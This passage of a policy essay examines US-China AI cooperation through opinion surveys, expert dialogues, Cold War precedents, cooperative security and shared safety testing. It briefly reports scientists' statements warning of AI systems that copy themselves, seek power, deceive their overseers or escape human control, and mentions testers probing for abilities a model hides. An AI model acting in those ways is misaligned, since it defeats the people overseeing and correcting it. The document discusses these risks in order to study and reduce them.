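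An older and narrower survey, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), asked directly about cooperation. It polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. About 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26 per cent agreed. Yet only 17 per cent thought AI could threaten human survival, and 43 per cent opposed a six-month pause in developing large AI systems, while 35 per cent supported one.

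These students include many of China's future officials and engineers, but they are not typical of the country. They also gave their WeChat account names to be paid, and supporting cooperation is the politically safe answer. Censorship makes Chinese fears even harder to observe. According to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, posts about self-driving car crashes have drawn wide attention before censors removed them.

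Americans seem more frightened of AI but unsure what to do about it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Seth and Quaggin reported that 36 per cent of American adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) in June said China was more advanced in AI. Most expert estimates put the United States ahead, so this belief is a misperception that could increase support for racing.

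Public opinion in both countries leaves some room for contact. In July 2026, 57 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation with China and 40 per cent preferred to limit its power, according to *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026). *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026), a survey of 2,506 people that ended on 1 January, found that Chinese opinion is more hostile, though many respondents still saw potential for cooperation. Among those who saw the United States as a security threat, 80 per cent worried about its economic influence and only 31 per cent about its democratic values. An American who thinks Chinese people mainly fear Western ideas would therefore misjudge how they are likely to see chip controls.

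### Talks between experts

Much of the detailed work on mutual understanding happens in Track II dialogues, in which scholars, former officials and company staff meet without representing their governments. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen such dialogues on AI since 2023, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began the longest-running series of meetings in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Private foundations fund the series. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes meetings in neutral countries.

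Participants soon found that they lacked shared definitions, which Brookings (2025) described as an obstacle to understanding each other's views precisely. The two sides responded by writing parallel glossaries. At a February 2025 meeting in Munich, for example, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each wrote its own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Separate definitions are useful because a single compromise text could hide differences that negotiators need to know about.

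The American definitions in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) count any event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population as an "existential risk." Many AI researchers reserve the term for human extinction or something comparably final. Without the glossary, a Chinese expert who heard an American warn of existential risk might not know which meaning was intended. But the definitions have no official status, and either government can ignore them.

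The International Dialogues on AI Safety concentrate on technical dangers. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has brought leading scientists from China and the West together five times since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Their statements have become more specific:

- Ditchley Park, England, October 2023: developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
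- Beijing, March 2024: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive the people overseeing it.
- Venice, September 2024: governments should prepare together for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their systems are safe, and fund independent research on checking compliance.
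- Shanghai, July 2025: developers and governments should act on evidence that AI systems can deceive people and escape human control.

The statements show that prominent scientists in both countries can describe the same dangers in the same words. But the people who attend already take those dangers seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence about officials or companies that don't.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise founded by Brian Tse, makes Chinese debates about AI accessible to foreigners. Its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, published since 2023, cover Chinese regulation, research and company practice in English. In May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, summarised the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. She supported exchanges on testing models but said China would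 not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone. An American negotiator would need to know this before proposing a finished testing standard.

These views are not Chinese policy, as the newsletter warns. A group that works for cooperation may also give more space to experts who favour it.

### Why the research survived and who reads it

Most of this work continued while official talks on AI were stalled. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay published by a China centre at the University of California San Diego, Yaqi Li distinguishes between cooperation on policy and cooperation on research. The two governments stopped coordinating policy after Trump returned to office in January 2025, but researchers kept producing shared vocabulary and risk assessments.

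Li gives three reasons. First, both countries face the same technical dangers, and neither loses when the other learns to recognise them. Second, AI has no mature equivalent of the UN's climate science panel, so informal networks fill the gap. Third, former colleagues from places such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI now work in both countries and can keep talking if one channel closes. Private funding also helped. Climate cooperation relied on the support of national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

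The argument about shared dangers is too simple, because knowing how an AI system could attack a power grid also helps an attacker. Li's account of personal networks and private funding is more convincing.

Track II dialogues have survived but have not gained much influence. In Washington, Li argues, the people who attend them and the people who brief Congress belong to separate professional circles. Foundations concerned with AI safety pay for the dialogues, while think tanks focused on military and economic competition dominate policy advice. Chinese researchers are closer to their government and have more influence at home, but their Western colleagues can't always tell whether they are hearing an independent opinion or an official message.

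Li proposes three remedies:

- Standards: appoint people to carry the results of Track II work to the bodies that write technical standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States and the committee known as TC260 in China.
- Recruitment: hire dialogue participants into government. Jade Leung took ideas and contacts from Oxford's centre to Britain's AI Safety Institute, where she became chief technology officer.
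- Briefing: have participants report regularly to policymakers. American officials should regard the dialogues "as intelligence, not concession".

The standards proposal needs more groundwork than Li suggests. Li writes that the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary precisely defines "frontier model", but the American glossary has no entry for the term.

Li also doubted that the Trump administration would agree to any framework for AI cooperation, but within months it agreed to one. Research networks may not deserve much of the credit. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos, an Anthropic model that convinced officials that dangerous capabilities already existed. Fear of a real system seems to have made the two governments want to talk, though years of expert dialogue may have given them ideas to use once they did.

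### Able Archer, 1983

Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, is a famous Cold War test of how dangerous misunderstanding can be. Officers rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons when relations with the Soviet Union were already terrible. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

Since 1981 Soviet intelligence had also been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, in an operation called RYaN. Officers abroad had orders to watch for clues such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that his colleagues in London didn't believe an attack was coming but reported such signs because Moscow had asked for them. The Soviet Union may therefore have come to understand the West less well even as it gathered more information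 about it.

During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer, advised against raising the American alert in response.

Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing war. A secret review for the president's intelligence advisers concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who collected many of the declassified documents in a 2016 book, considers the danger real. Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders knew it was an exercise and did not expect an attack. American intelligence had reached a similar view in 1984.

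Able Archer is therefore weak evidence that misunderstanding nearly caused a nuclear war. It is better evidence of how little each side knew about the other, since American analysts still disagreed years later about whether Soviet leaders had been afraid.

Ronald Reagan's response that month is more instructive. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended it. He made a conciliatory speech in January 1984. He had changed his mind about what Soviet leaders feared, though he still did not trust the Soviet Union. This better understanding made him more willing to talk, but other things also influenced him, including a briefing on nuclear war plans. The major arms agreements had to wait until Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal, took power.

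AI could cause similar misreadings. Xiao warns that a government may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, and that AI's speed would leave it little time to check.

### Hostility, delay and spying

Critics can object that better knowledge may confirm each side's fears. China might learn that Washington intends to keep it behind in AI, as Bessent has more or less said in public. Americans might learn that Chinese developers are careless. The column in Jewish World Review reported that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

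Sometimes this objection will be right, and the country that learns the truth will race harder. But a hostile rival is not necessarily reckless. If it fears losing control of its own AI, it may still accept limits that protect both countries, whereas a reckless rival may not. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is reckless may miss a deal or accept one that the rival will break.

A more practical worry is that one side could use talks to gain time. ChinaTalk reported that Beijing was unenthusiastic about AI talks before the May summit, then decided that they had no major downside. If so, attending is weak evidence of sincerity. Xiao recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. That would improve the atmosphere, but if meetings were frequent, it could also delay chip controls for months.

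Both sides can also use talks to gather intelligence, as Li's advice to treat them as intelligence shows. This is partly the purpose of talks, because each government should want the other to know its fears and what it means by the terms it uses. The danger is that participants may also learn about training methods, unreleased capabilities and security weaknesses. Organisers can keep those subjects off the agenda, but they can't stop participants from drawing conclusions about them.

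### People, translation, visas and briefing

Mutual understanding would cost far less than a data centre, but both governments would have to provide some things they now leave mostly to universities and foundations.

Each government would need officials who understand both AI and the other country. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities know most about frontier AI, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. Seconding staff from laboratories and universities to government could narrow this gap, provided those staff do not represent their employers' interests.

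Translators would have to publish their work in a form that others can check. CSIS, a Washington think tank, prints the Chinese alongside the English in its translation of *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, a Chinese article on what an AI dialogue could cover. The two governments could do the same for every text the AI Dialogue produces, and list separately any terms they disagree on, starting with "super intelligence" and *anquan*.

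Researchers would need visas and some assurance that attending a meeting will not count against them. Xiao says that direct contact has become harder and that experts worry about future travel, so she recommends online meetings or venues in third countries. Both governments would have to tell their border and security agencies which exchanges they approve.

Regular briefings would have to reach people who make decisions, including those who distrust the effort. In Washington, that means the congressional committees that write chip rules as well as the officials who run the dialogue. Beijing would also have to give foreigners more information. As of September, Xiao writes, it had not publicly stated an agenda or specific aims for the talks, which left the United States to define much of what they were about.

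## Cooperative security: each side's safety depends on the other's

In cooperative security, possible adversaries agree to be open about some activities and to limit others, so that attack becomes harder to prepare and less feared. This goes further than mutual understanding, because knowing what a rival intends does not make its technology less dangerous. The two sides remain rivals, but each accepts that the other's fear, carelessness or weak security can endanger it, so each has a selfish reason to help the other.

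### From common security to cooperative security

The idea began as "common security", the title of a 1982 report by an independent commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister. Its 17 members included Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions*. *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a book from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, defines the idea as the principle that no country can make itself secure in the long run through military decisions it takes alone, because its security also depends on how possible adversaries act and react.

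*Common Security* (2007), an entry in a lexicon of Asian security terms, lists the commission's six principles. All nations have a right to security, force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes, and states should show restraint in their national policies. Military superiority cannot bring security, so countries need to reduce the number of weapons they hold and limit how capable those weapons are. They should also avoid linking arms talks to political events. The commission wanted common security to replace deterrence altogether.

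John Steinbruner, an American scholar at the Brookings Institution, used the term "cooperative security" in a 1988 article to distinguish his approach. According to *Cooperative Security* (2015), from the same lexicon, his main proposal was that American and Soviet forces adopt essentially defensive postures. He and two other defence experts developed the idea in *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (Carter, Perry and Steinbruner, 1992), which defines its purpose as preventing war, mainly by "preventing the means for successful aggression from being assembled" (quoted in Cohen and Mihalka, *Cooperative Security*, 2001). Countries that no longer faced such means would not need to prepare against them.

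Common security is thus a claim about where safety comes from, while cooperative security is a system for providing it. Carnegie Quarterly's *Cooperative Engagement* (1994) describes how a larger group around the three men thought it would work:

- States accept the defence of their own territory as the only legitimate aim of national armed forces.
- They regulate the size, equipment, investment and operations of those forces.
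- They report on themselves, exchange information and check each other's reports independently.
- They comply because the limits suit their own security and others are keeping them, and only secondarily because they fear punishment.

The group conceded that such a system would probably never be complete. Two of its members later had a chance to try parts of it as US defence secretary, Perry from 1994 and Carter from 2015.

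### Alliances, arms control and deterrence

Cooperative security differs from two older arrangements with similar names. In collective defence, states promise to help each other against an enemy outside the group, as NATO members do. An alliance of democracies that pooled its AI to stay ahead of China would be another example. In collective security, states promise to act together against any aggressor, including a member of the group, which was the plan for the League of Nations. *Collective Defence* (2015) credits this distinction to the political scientist Arnold Wolfers. Both arrangements are responses to an attack, whereas cooperative security is meant to stop states from preparing for one.

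Arms control overlaps more with cooperative security. Cohen and Mihalka's volume treats nearly every arms control treaty as an example of it, but warns that one-off treaties do not necessarily make countries safer in other areas. A treaty can cap the number of missiles while both sides continue planning to destroy each other.

Under deterrence, a state refrains from attacking because it expects unacceptable retaliation, a threat its rival can make without its consent. According to a chapter published by Brookings, advocates of cooperative security did not expect to abolish deterrence at once, but they wanted it to matter less than reassurance.

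*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to AI under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction". According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence will either control it, which threatens its rivals, or lose control of it, which threatens everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage may be enough to stop it.

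Deterrence by sabotage works only while each side's AI projects remain vulnerable to the other, so better security at a Chinese laboratory would weaken that deterrence. Under cooperative security, the United States might welcome the same improvement because it would also keep out thieves and terrorists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the threat of sabotage would deter only leaders who already believed in it, and that advances in chips and algorithms would probably make deterrence temporary. Sabotage could also escalate to nuclear war, though they acknowledge that an unrestrained race could too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond that the right stabilising measures could help. Some of these measures would probably need the rival's agreement, so even deterrence may depend on some cooperation.

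### How a rival's competence can help

The case for applying cooperative security to AI starts from dangers that cross borders. Xiao Qian, in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where AI could give small groups abilities that once required a state. Neither government can remove these dangers alone, because a group that one country shuts out can use the other country's models, laboratories or networks. Each therefore benefits if the other can stop such groups. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers".

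An example with invented numbers shows how strong this interest could be. Suppose a criminal group can try the best American and Chinese models, and the American safeguards fail 10 per cent of the time and the Chinese ones 40 per cent. If the failures are independent, the group has a 46 per cent chance of getting help from at least one model (1 − 0.9 × 0.6). Halving the American failure rate lowers that chance only to 43 per cent, while halving the Chinese rate lowers it to 28 per cent. In this example, Americans would gain much more from better Chinese safeguards than from better American ones.

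The calculation leaves out models from third countries, which could undo much of the gain. It also covers only one kind of danger. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American fears that Chinese attackers will turn American models against US infrastructure, and similar Chinese fears about the United States. Greater Chinese skill would not reassure Americans who worry about the Chinese government itself.

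Carter and his co-authors wrote that the 1992 concept did not directly address violence by groups below the level of the state, because they were concerned with established armies. In *Cooperative Security*, an entry in the International Encyclopedia of Political Science, Steinbruner later described an argument for widening the concept: if civil violence and terrorism have replaced invasion as the main threat, even the United States has reason to cooperate against them.

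### A worked case: a group that neither government controls

A criminal group that neither government sponsors could use a downloadable AI model to search for flaws in software that both American and Chinese hospitals run. Some of its members might also talk about making a biological weapon. Either country's hospitals could be the group's first victims.

The first job is for each country to tell the other when its testers find that new models have become much better at this kind of attack. It would explain what the models can do and how the testers measured it, without needing to hand over the models or any instructions for an attack. Bessent asked for something close to this in November, when he proposed exchanging testing methods and having a channel to report risks, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report from Phoenix Television in Hong Kong.

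Next, someone has to repair the software, but both governments have mixed motives because an unrepaired flaw is useful for spying. American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to reveal and which to keep secret. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and Western analysts suspect that some of these reports reach Chinese intelligence. The two governments could begin with a short list of civilian systems, such as hospitals and water supplies, and promise to report any flaw they find in them straight to the manufacturer. Hospitals would then need time to install the repair before anyone published the details. Each government would give up some chances to spy in exchange for safer hospitals.

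A group with instructions for making a biological weapon would still need materials, including DNA, which some companies make to order. Both governments could require these companies to screen orders and verify customers' identities. If only one country did so, the group could order from the other. AI developers would also test their models for dangerous biological knowledge before release and let only verified researchers access it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports early joint experiments and shared testing platforms for AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but says that international testing of frontier AI risks has few participants.

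Finally, each government would have developers secure their most dangerous models against theft, since a thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy. Openly published models are a harder problem because nobody can recall them. MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, yet Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 around the same time. Safeguards on closed models can also block defenders, as they did at Hugging Face, so any restrictions would need to give hospitals and other defenders in both countries quick access.

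Most of these measures would help each country even if the other did less than it had promised. That makes them easier to start than a mutual limit on AI development, which either country could exploit by cheating.

### Nunn-Lugar, 1991 to 2014

The best precedent for helping a rival to be competent is the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries that could barely pay the people guarding them. Americans had feared for decades that Moscow would use these weapons, and now also feared that it would lose them. Through the programme, the United States paid for and helped carry out work to secure or destroy part of the arsenal.

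Nunn and David Hamburg, the president of the Carnegie Corporation, inspired a project on cooperative security that, according to Steinbruner's encyclopedia entry, played a direct part in starting the programme. The entry puts American financial assistance to Russia at about $1.8 billion between 1991 and 2007. The two countries worked together to deactivate around 2,500 missiles, bombers and other delivery systems, and cooperated at nearly all the permanent sites of Russia's nuclear forces. The programme also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the Soviet warheads on their territory by 1996.

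Cooperation never replaced deterrence. Steinbruner points out that the United States kept enough weapons on alert to devastate Russia and threaten its ability to retaliate, which limited how closely the two militaries could work together. Russia announced in 2012 that it would not renew the main agreement, which expired in June 2013 and was followed by a narrower arrangement. In December 2014, months after seizing Crimea, Russia told the United States it was ending most of their remaining joint work on nuclear security.

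This history partly supports both sides of the argument. Two former enemies kept up practical cooperation for more than 20 years, but the cooperation ended when open hostility returned. The end of the programme did not bring back the missiles they had destroyed, and repairs to hospital software would also last after cooperation ended. Secure storage of AI models, however, would need constant upkeep, and destroying one copy of a model does little good if another exists.

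China in 2026 is also very different from Russia in 1992. It doesn't need American money, and it values AI rather than seeing it as a surplus to get rid of. It is very unlikely to let American technicians into its laboratories without similar access in return. An AI programme would therefore have to place matching obligations on both countries, with each government paying for its own.

### The Global Security Initiative and "strategic stability"

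Chinese leaders' language sounds much like the Palme Commission's. The Global Security Initiative, which Xi launched on 21 April 2022, centres on "indivisible security", the principle that one state should not seek safety at the expense of another. China Diplomacy, an official website, claims that more than 130 countries and international organisations have supported the initiative or engaged with it, though engaging with it is a much weaker commitment than supporting it.

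Accepting the initiative would require more of Washington than the shared vocabulary suggests. It opposes rival blocs and unilateral sanctions, which in practice means American alliances in Asia and probably chip controls. American critics also distrust its timing. Russia had cited indivisible security in its complaints about NATO before invading Ukraine, and Xi took up the phrase two months after the invasion. These critics think the principle gives a large country a veto over its neighbours' alliances. The Americans who developed cooperative security also worried about states that feel threatened, but they proposed limits on every member's forces and ways to check them. The initiative has no comparable inspection system.

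The second, newer Chinese formula is "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Trump and Xi agreed to build when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has an incentive to strike first. *A new vision of China-U.S. relations* (Teng, 2026) reports that Xi defines it more broadly, as cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a peace that both sides can expect to last. An article in China-US Focus includes AI governance among the areas where cooperation should grow.

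The American text based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity" and stressed trade. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares it with foreign minister Wang Yi's explanation, which included respect for China's "core interests". The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, which comes first among those interests.

Critics think China will use the formula to control American behaviour. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* predicts that Beijing will present arms sales to Taiwan as violations of a relationship the White House endorsed. Nye (2026), in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, makes the same prediction about tariffs and export controls. Nye also reads the formula as a downgrade, because earlier ones led with partnership or cooperation and this one leads with stability. That reading is hard to reconcile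 with Xi's definition, which puts cooperation first.

In one early test, Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen days after Washington moved to tighten chip controls. Xi may simply have wanted the meeting more than an argument over the controls, but Beijing did not treat them as a reason to abandon the relationship. Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, argues in a podcast interview, *From Zero-Sum Competition to Constructive Strategic Stability* (Swaine and Anderson, 2026), that the United States should take stability seriously because it would serve American interests better than zero-sum competition.

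The United States can work with China on hospital software without accepting China's definition of either phrase. The two governments would be wise to put any such agreement in a separate text that mentions neither phrase.

### Telling defence from offence

The most serious objection to cooperative security for AI is that defensive and offensive AI look alike. Cooperative security depends on states being able to protect themselves without alarming others. When outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a peaceful state can protect itself and show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive weapons, while a state that buys offensive weapons gives others warning. Jervis's two conditions for a severe security dilemma combine to give four cases.

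| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell them apart | The most dangerous case: even peaceful states arm as if for attack | States alarm each other but can protect themselves at a bearable cost |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggressors remain a threat | The safest case |

The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, because an army needs large numbers of them for a surprise invasion. Frontier AI has no equivalent of these weapons, since the same model can serve defence or attack and a data centre looks the same from outside either way.

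Even conventional weapons can be harder to classify as offensive or defensive than they seem. Jervis noted that air defences look purely defensive, yet Egypt needed them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Better computer security could also support an attack, since a country with safe networks would have less to fear from retaliation. Countries can also misread each other without any new technology. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

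The objection holds for models but is weaker for how people use them. Reporting a flaw to the manufacturer is defensive because it destroys the flaw's value as a weapon. Screening DNA orders also threatens no other country. A government that gave hospitals and power companies early access to a new model would look different from one that gave it only to its cyber command, although it could also give its cyber command access in secret. Cooperation can therefore start with clearly defensive activities. It can't show that a government has no offensive programme, and neither government would believe such a claim.

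### Taiwan

Cooperative security treats defence of a state's own territory as the only legitimate military aim, which makes it hard to apply to Taiwan because Beijing considers the island part of China. Chinese officials could call an invasion the defence of their territory and American weapons for the island a threat to it. American officials would see the invasion as the kind of aggression that cooperative security should prevent. Rules about defensive forces can't settle this while the two sides disagree about which territory China is entitled to defend.

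One reply is that protecting hospitals from criminals doesn't require agreement about Taiwan. The Palme Commission's advice against linking arms talks to political events was meant for such cases. But Beijing has linked talks to Taiwan before. It suspended several channels with Washington in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, and it halted arms control talks in July 2024 over arms sales. Joint work on AI could stop in the same way, perhaps during a crisis, when it would be most useful. This is another reason to prefer measures that keep working when talks are suspended.

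Another disagreement is whether the partners must have similar values. Cohen argues that members of a cooperative security system must share liberal democratic values, which would exclude China. Mihalka, his co-author, disagrees and points to South-East Asia, where very different kinds of governments have avoided war with one another, though he expects such states to cooperate less deeply than democracies do. A limited agreement against non-state groups fits his view better than a full security system would.

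### Private laboratories

The leading AI laboratories belong to companies, so a president's promise about Anthropic's or Moonshot's next model, unlike a promise to withdraw tanks, depends on people who answer to investors. Companies also cite the rivalry when they lobby against restrictions. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that so much of the American stock market's value depends on AI that no government would want to put it at risk.

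Private ownership makes agreement harder, but both governments have considerable power over their laboratories. According to MacCarthy, American officials had by July 2026 used export controls to decide which models companies could release and to whom, and China could adapt its existing review of AI-generated content to control releases on safety grounds. He proposes that independent auditors test every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers before release. The United States could then require the websites and cloud companies that distribute foreign open models to carry only certified ones.

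Laboratories would resist showing their secrets to a foreign rival, but they may not have to. They could report to their own government, which would pass on a redacted summary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a similar suggestion for reassuring an adversary without giving up any advantage. The other side would have to decide how far to believe a summary it could not check, though for a warning about criminals, it could test whether the finding held up in its own models.

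## Separate safety work with shared methods

Cooperative security would oblige each government to do things for the other's benefit, such as reporting flaws in hospital software. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which imposes no obligations on either government. Each country makes its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and the two exchange methods and information. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus because he doubts that any with real force are possible yet.

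Sheehan starts from the premise that nobody knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Until someone does, he thinks it matters more that both governments get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things, so the most important decisions will be domestic. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties pursue common goals independently, from collaboration, in which they pursue them jointly. Sheehan is proposing coordination, so neither country could stop the other's safety work by walking out.

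Sheehan doesn't expect the talks to produce trust in the other side's intentions, but they would build confidence in its competence. The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger "very seriously", but detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and tried to build safeguards. An official who can explain how testers look for abilities that a model is hiding, and where the method fails, has probably done some of the work.

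Competence is harder to fake than goodwill, but the talks would show only what the participants know. A government could send excellent scientists whose advice its companies ignore. Sheehan accepts that people who understand a danger may not act on it. He still thinks the knowledge is worth having, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume there are none, which gives them a reason to hurry.

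The approach also depends on each government wanting safety for its own benefit. In June 2026, an analyst quoted by China Daily, a state newspaper, similarly called cooperation on shared risks "responsible self-protection". Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for AI companies to manage risks with the government. But in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, ChinaTechNews.com reported. If that reluctance prevailed, the United States would have little safety policy to parallel China's.

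### From exchange to red lines

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's idea and set limits on it. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in return for the other doing so. The talks wouldn't aim at a treaty or even at shared norms, although red lines might come up once the two sides had built some confidence.

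MacCarthy and Schonander would model any joint statement on the one Biden and Xi made in 2024 on nuclear weapons. They write that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and that the two negotiated only when and how to say so. Their agenda follows *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), a Foreign Affairs article that called for a shared understanding of risk and an exchange of best practices.

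Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, hopes the dialogue could go further and set up a way to manage crises, with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Drawing such lines would be much harder than comparing tests. A red line on model theft, for example, would require the two governments to agree on whether distillation is theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider Triolo's proposal too ambitious for the next phase.

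They also object to McGuire, whom they quote as wanting agreements that would constrain Chinese AI and, to a lesser extent, American AI. McGuire's own article for the Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic than this suggests. He writes that China is "far less likely" to accept such constraints than it was to accept the nuclear statement. He argues that Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance in nuclear talks until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience. For now, he too supports narrow talks on safety.

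Even opponents of limits can accept this much cooperation. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes continuous dialogue and voluntary norms. It warns that finance ministries may be tempted to negotiate binding commitments and measurable targets because these look like results after a summit.

### What each exchange could give away

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of sharing safety methods with a rival. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the country that shares, expose other secrets (such as how a power grid works), or let the rival do harm directly, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They judged written protocols and research on ways to check claims about AI systems to be less risky than other areas. Cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations, meaning tests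 of what models can do, seemed harder.

This creates a conflict, because nearly everyone wants the official talks to start with testing, including Bessent, Sheehan and Scott Singer, one of Bucknall's co-authors. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), compares AI tests to crash tests for cars. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because "testing" covers everything from a checklist to the exact prompts that draw a dangerous answer out of a model. The risk of each kind of exchange depends mostly on its level of detail.

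Threat reports describe how people misuse models or how models misbehave. A report that criminals are using AI to impersonate hospital suppliers gives little away. If it includes the attack code, it hands over a weapon, and if it explains how investigators caught the group, it shows others how to avoid being caught. Governments will also hold back reports on methods they use themselves. Werbach points out that AI can find unknown software flaws or help to recruit spies, and that neither country is likely to give up such uses. (Urgent warnings would go through the separate channel for incidents that threaten national security, described by Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.)

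Test protocols set out who tests a model, for how long and when they test it again. Singer suggests comparing how each country organises its red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He also notes that a single test is not enough, because developers update models after release and users discover new abilities. Sharing these protocols doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best, is more sensitive because the same techniques can be used to improve models. Bucknall and colleagues recall that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and that developers later built the instruction into some products. Test questions can be sensitive too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a developer could use a test of hacking ability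 to train a model to hack.

Evaluation results reveal how strong a model is, perhaps before its release. If American testers reported that a new model could break into most hospital networks, Chinese developers would learn that this was possible and their government would learn that it was behind, which could speed up a race. Testers could instead report only that a model had reached the level at which their own rules require extra safeguards, but the two countries' levels might not match. Both countries could address this mismatch by running the same harmless tests at home, using software such as Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute publishes. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk of exposing secrets by sharing such software.

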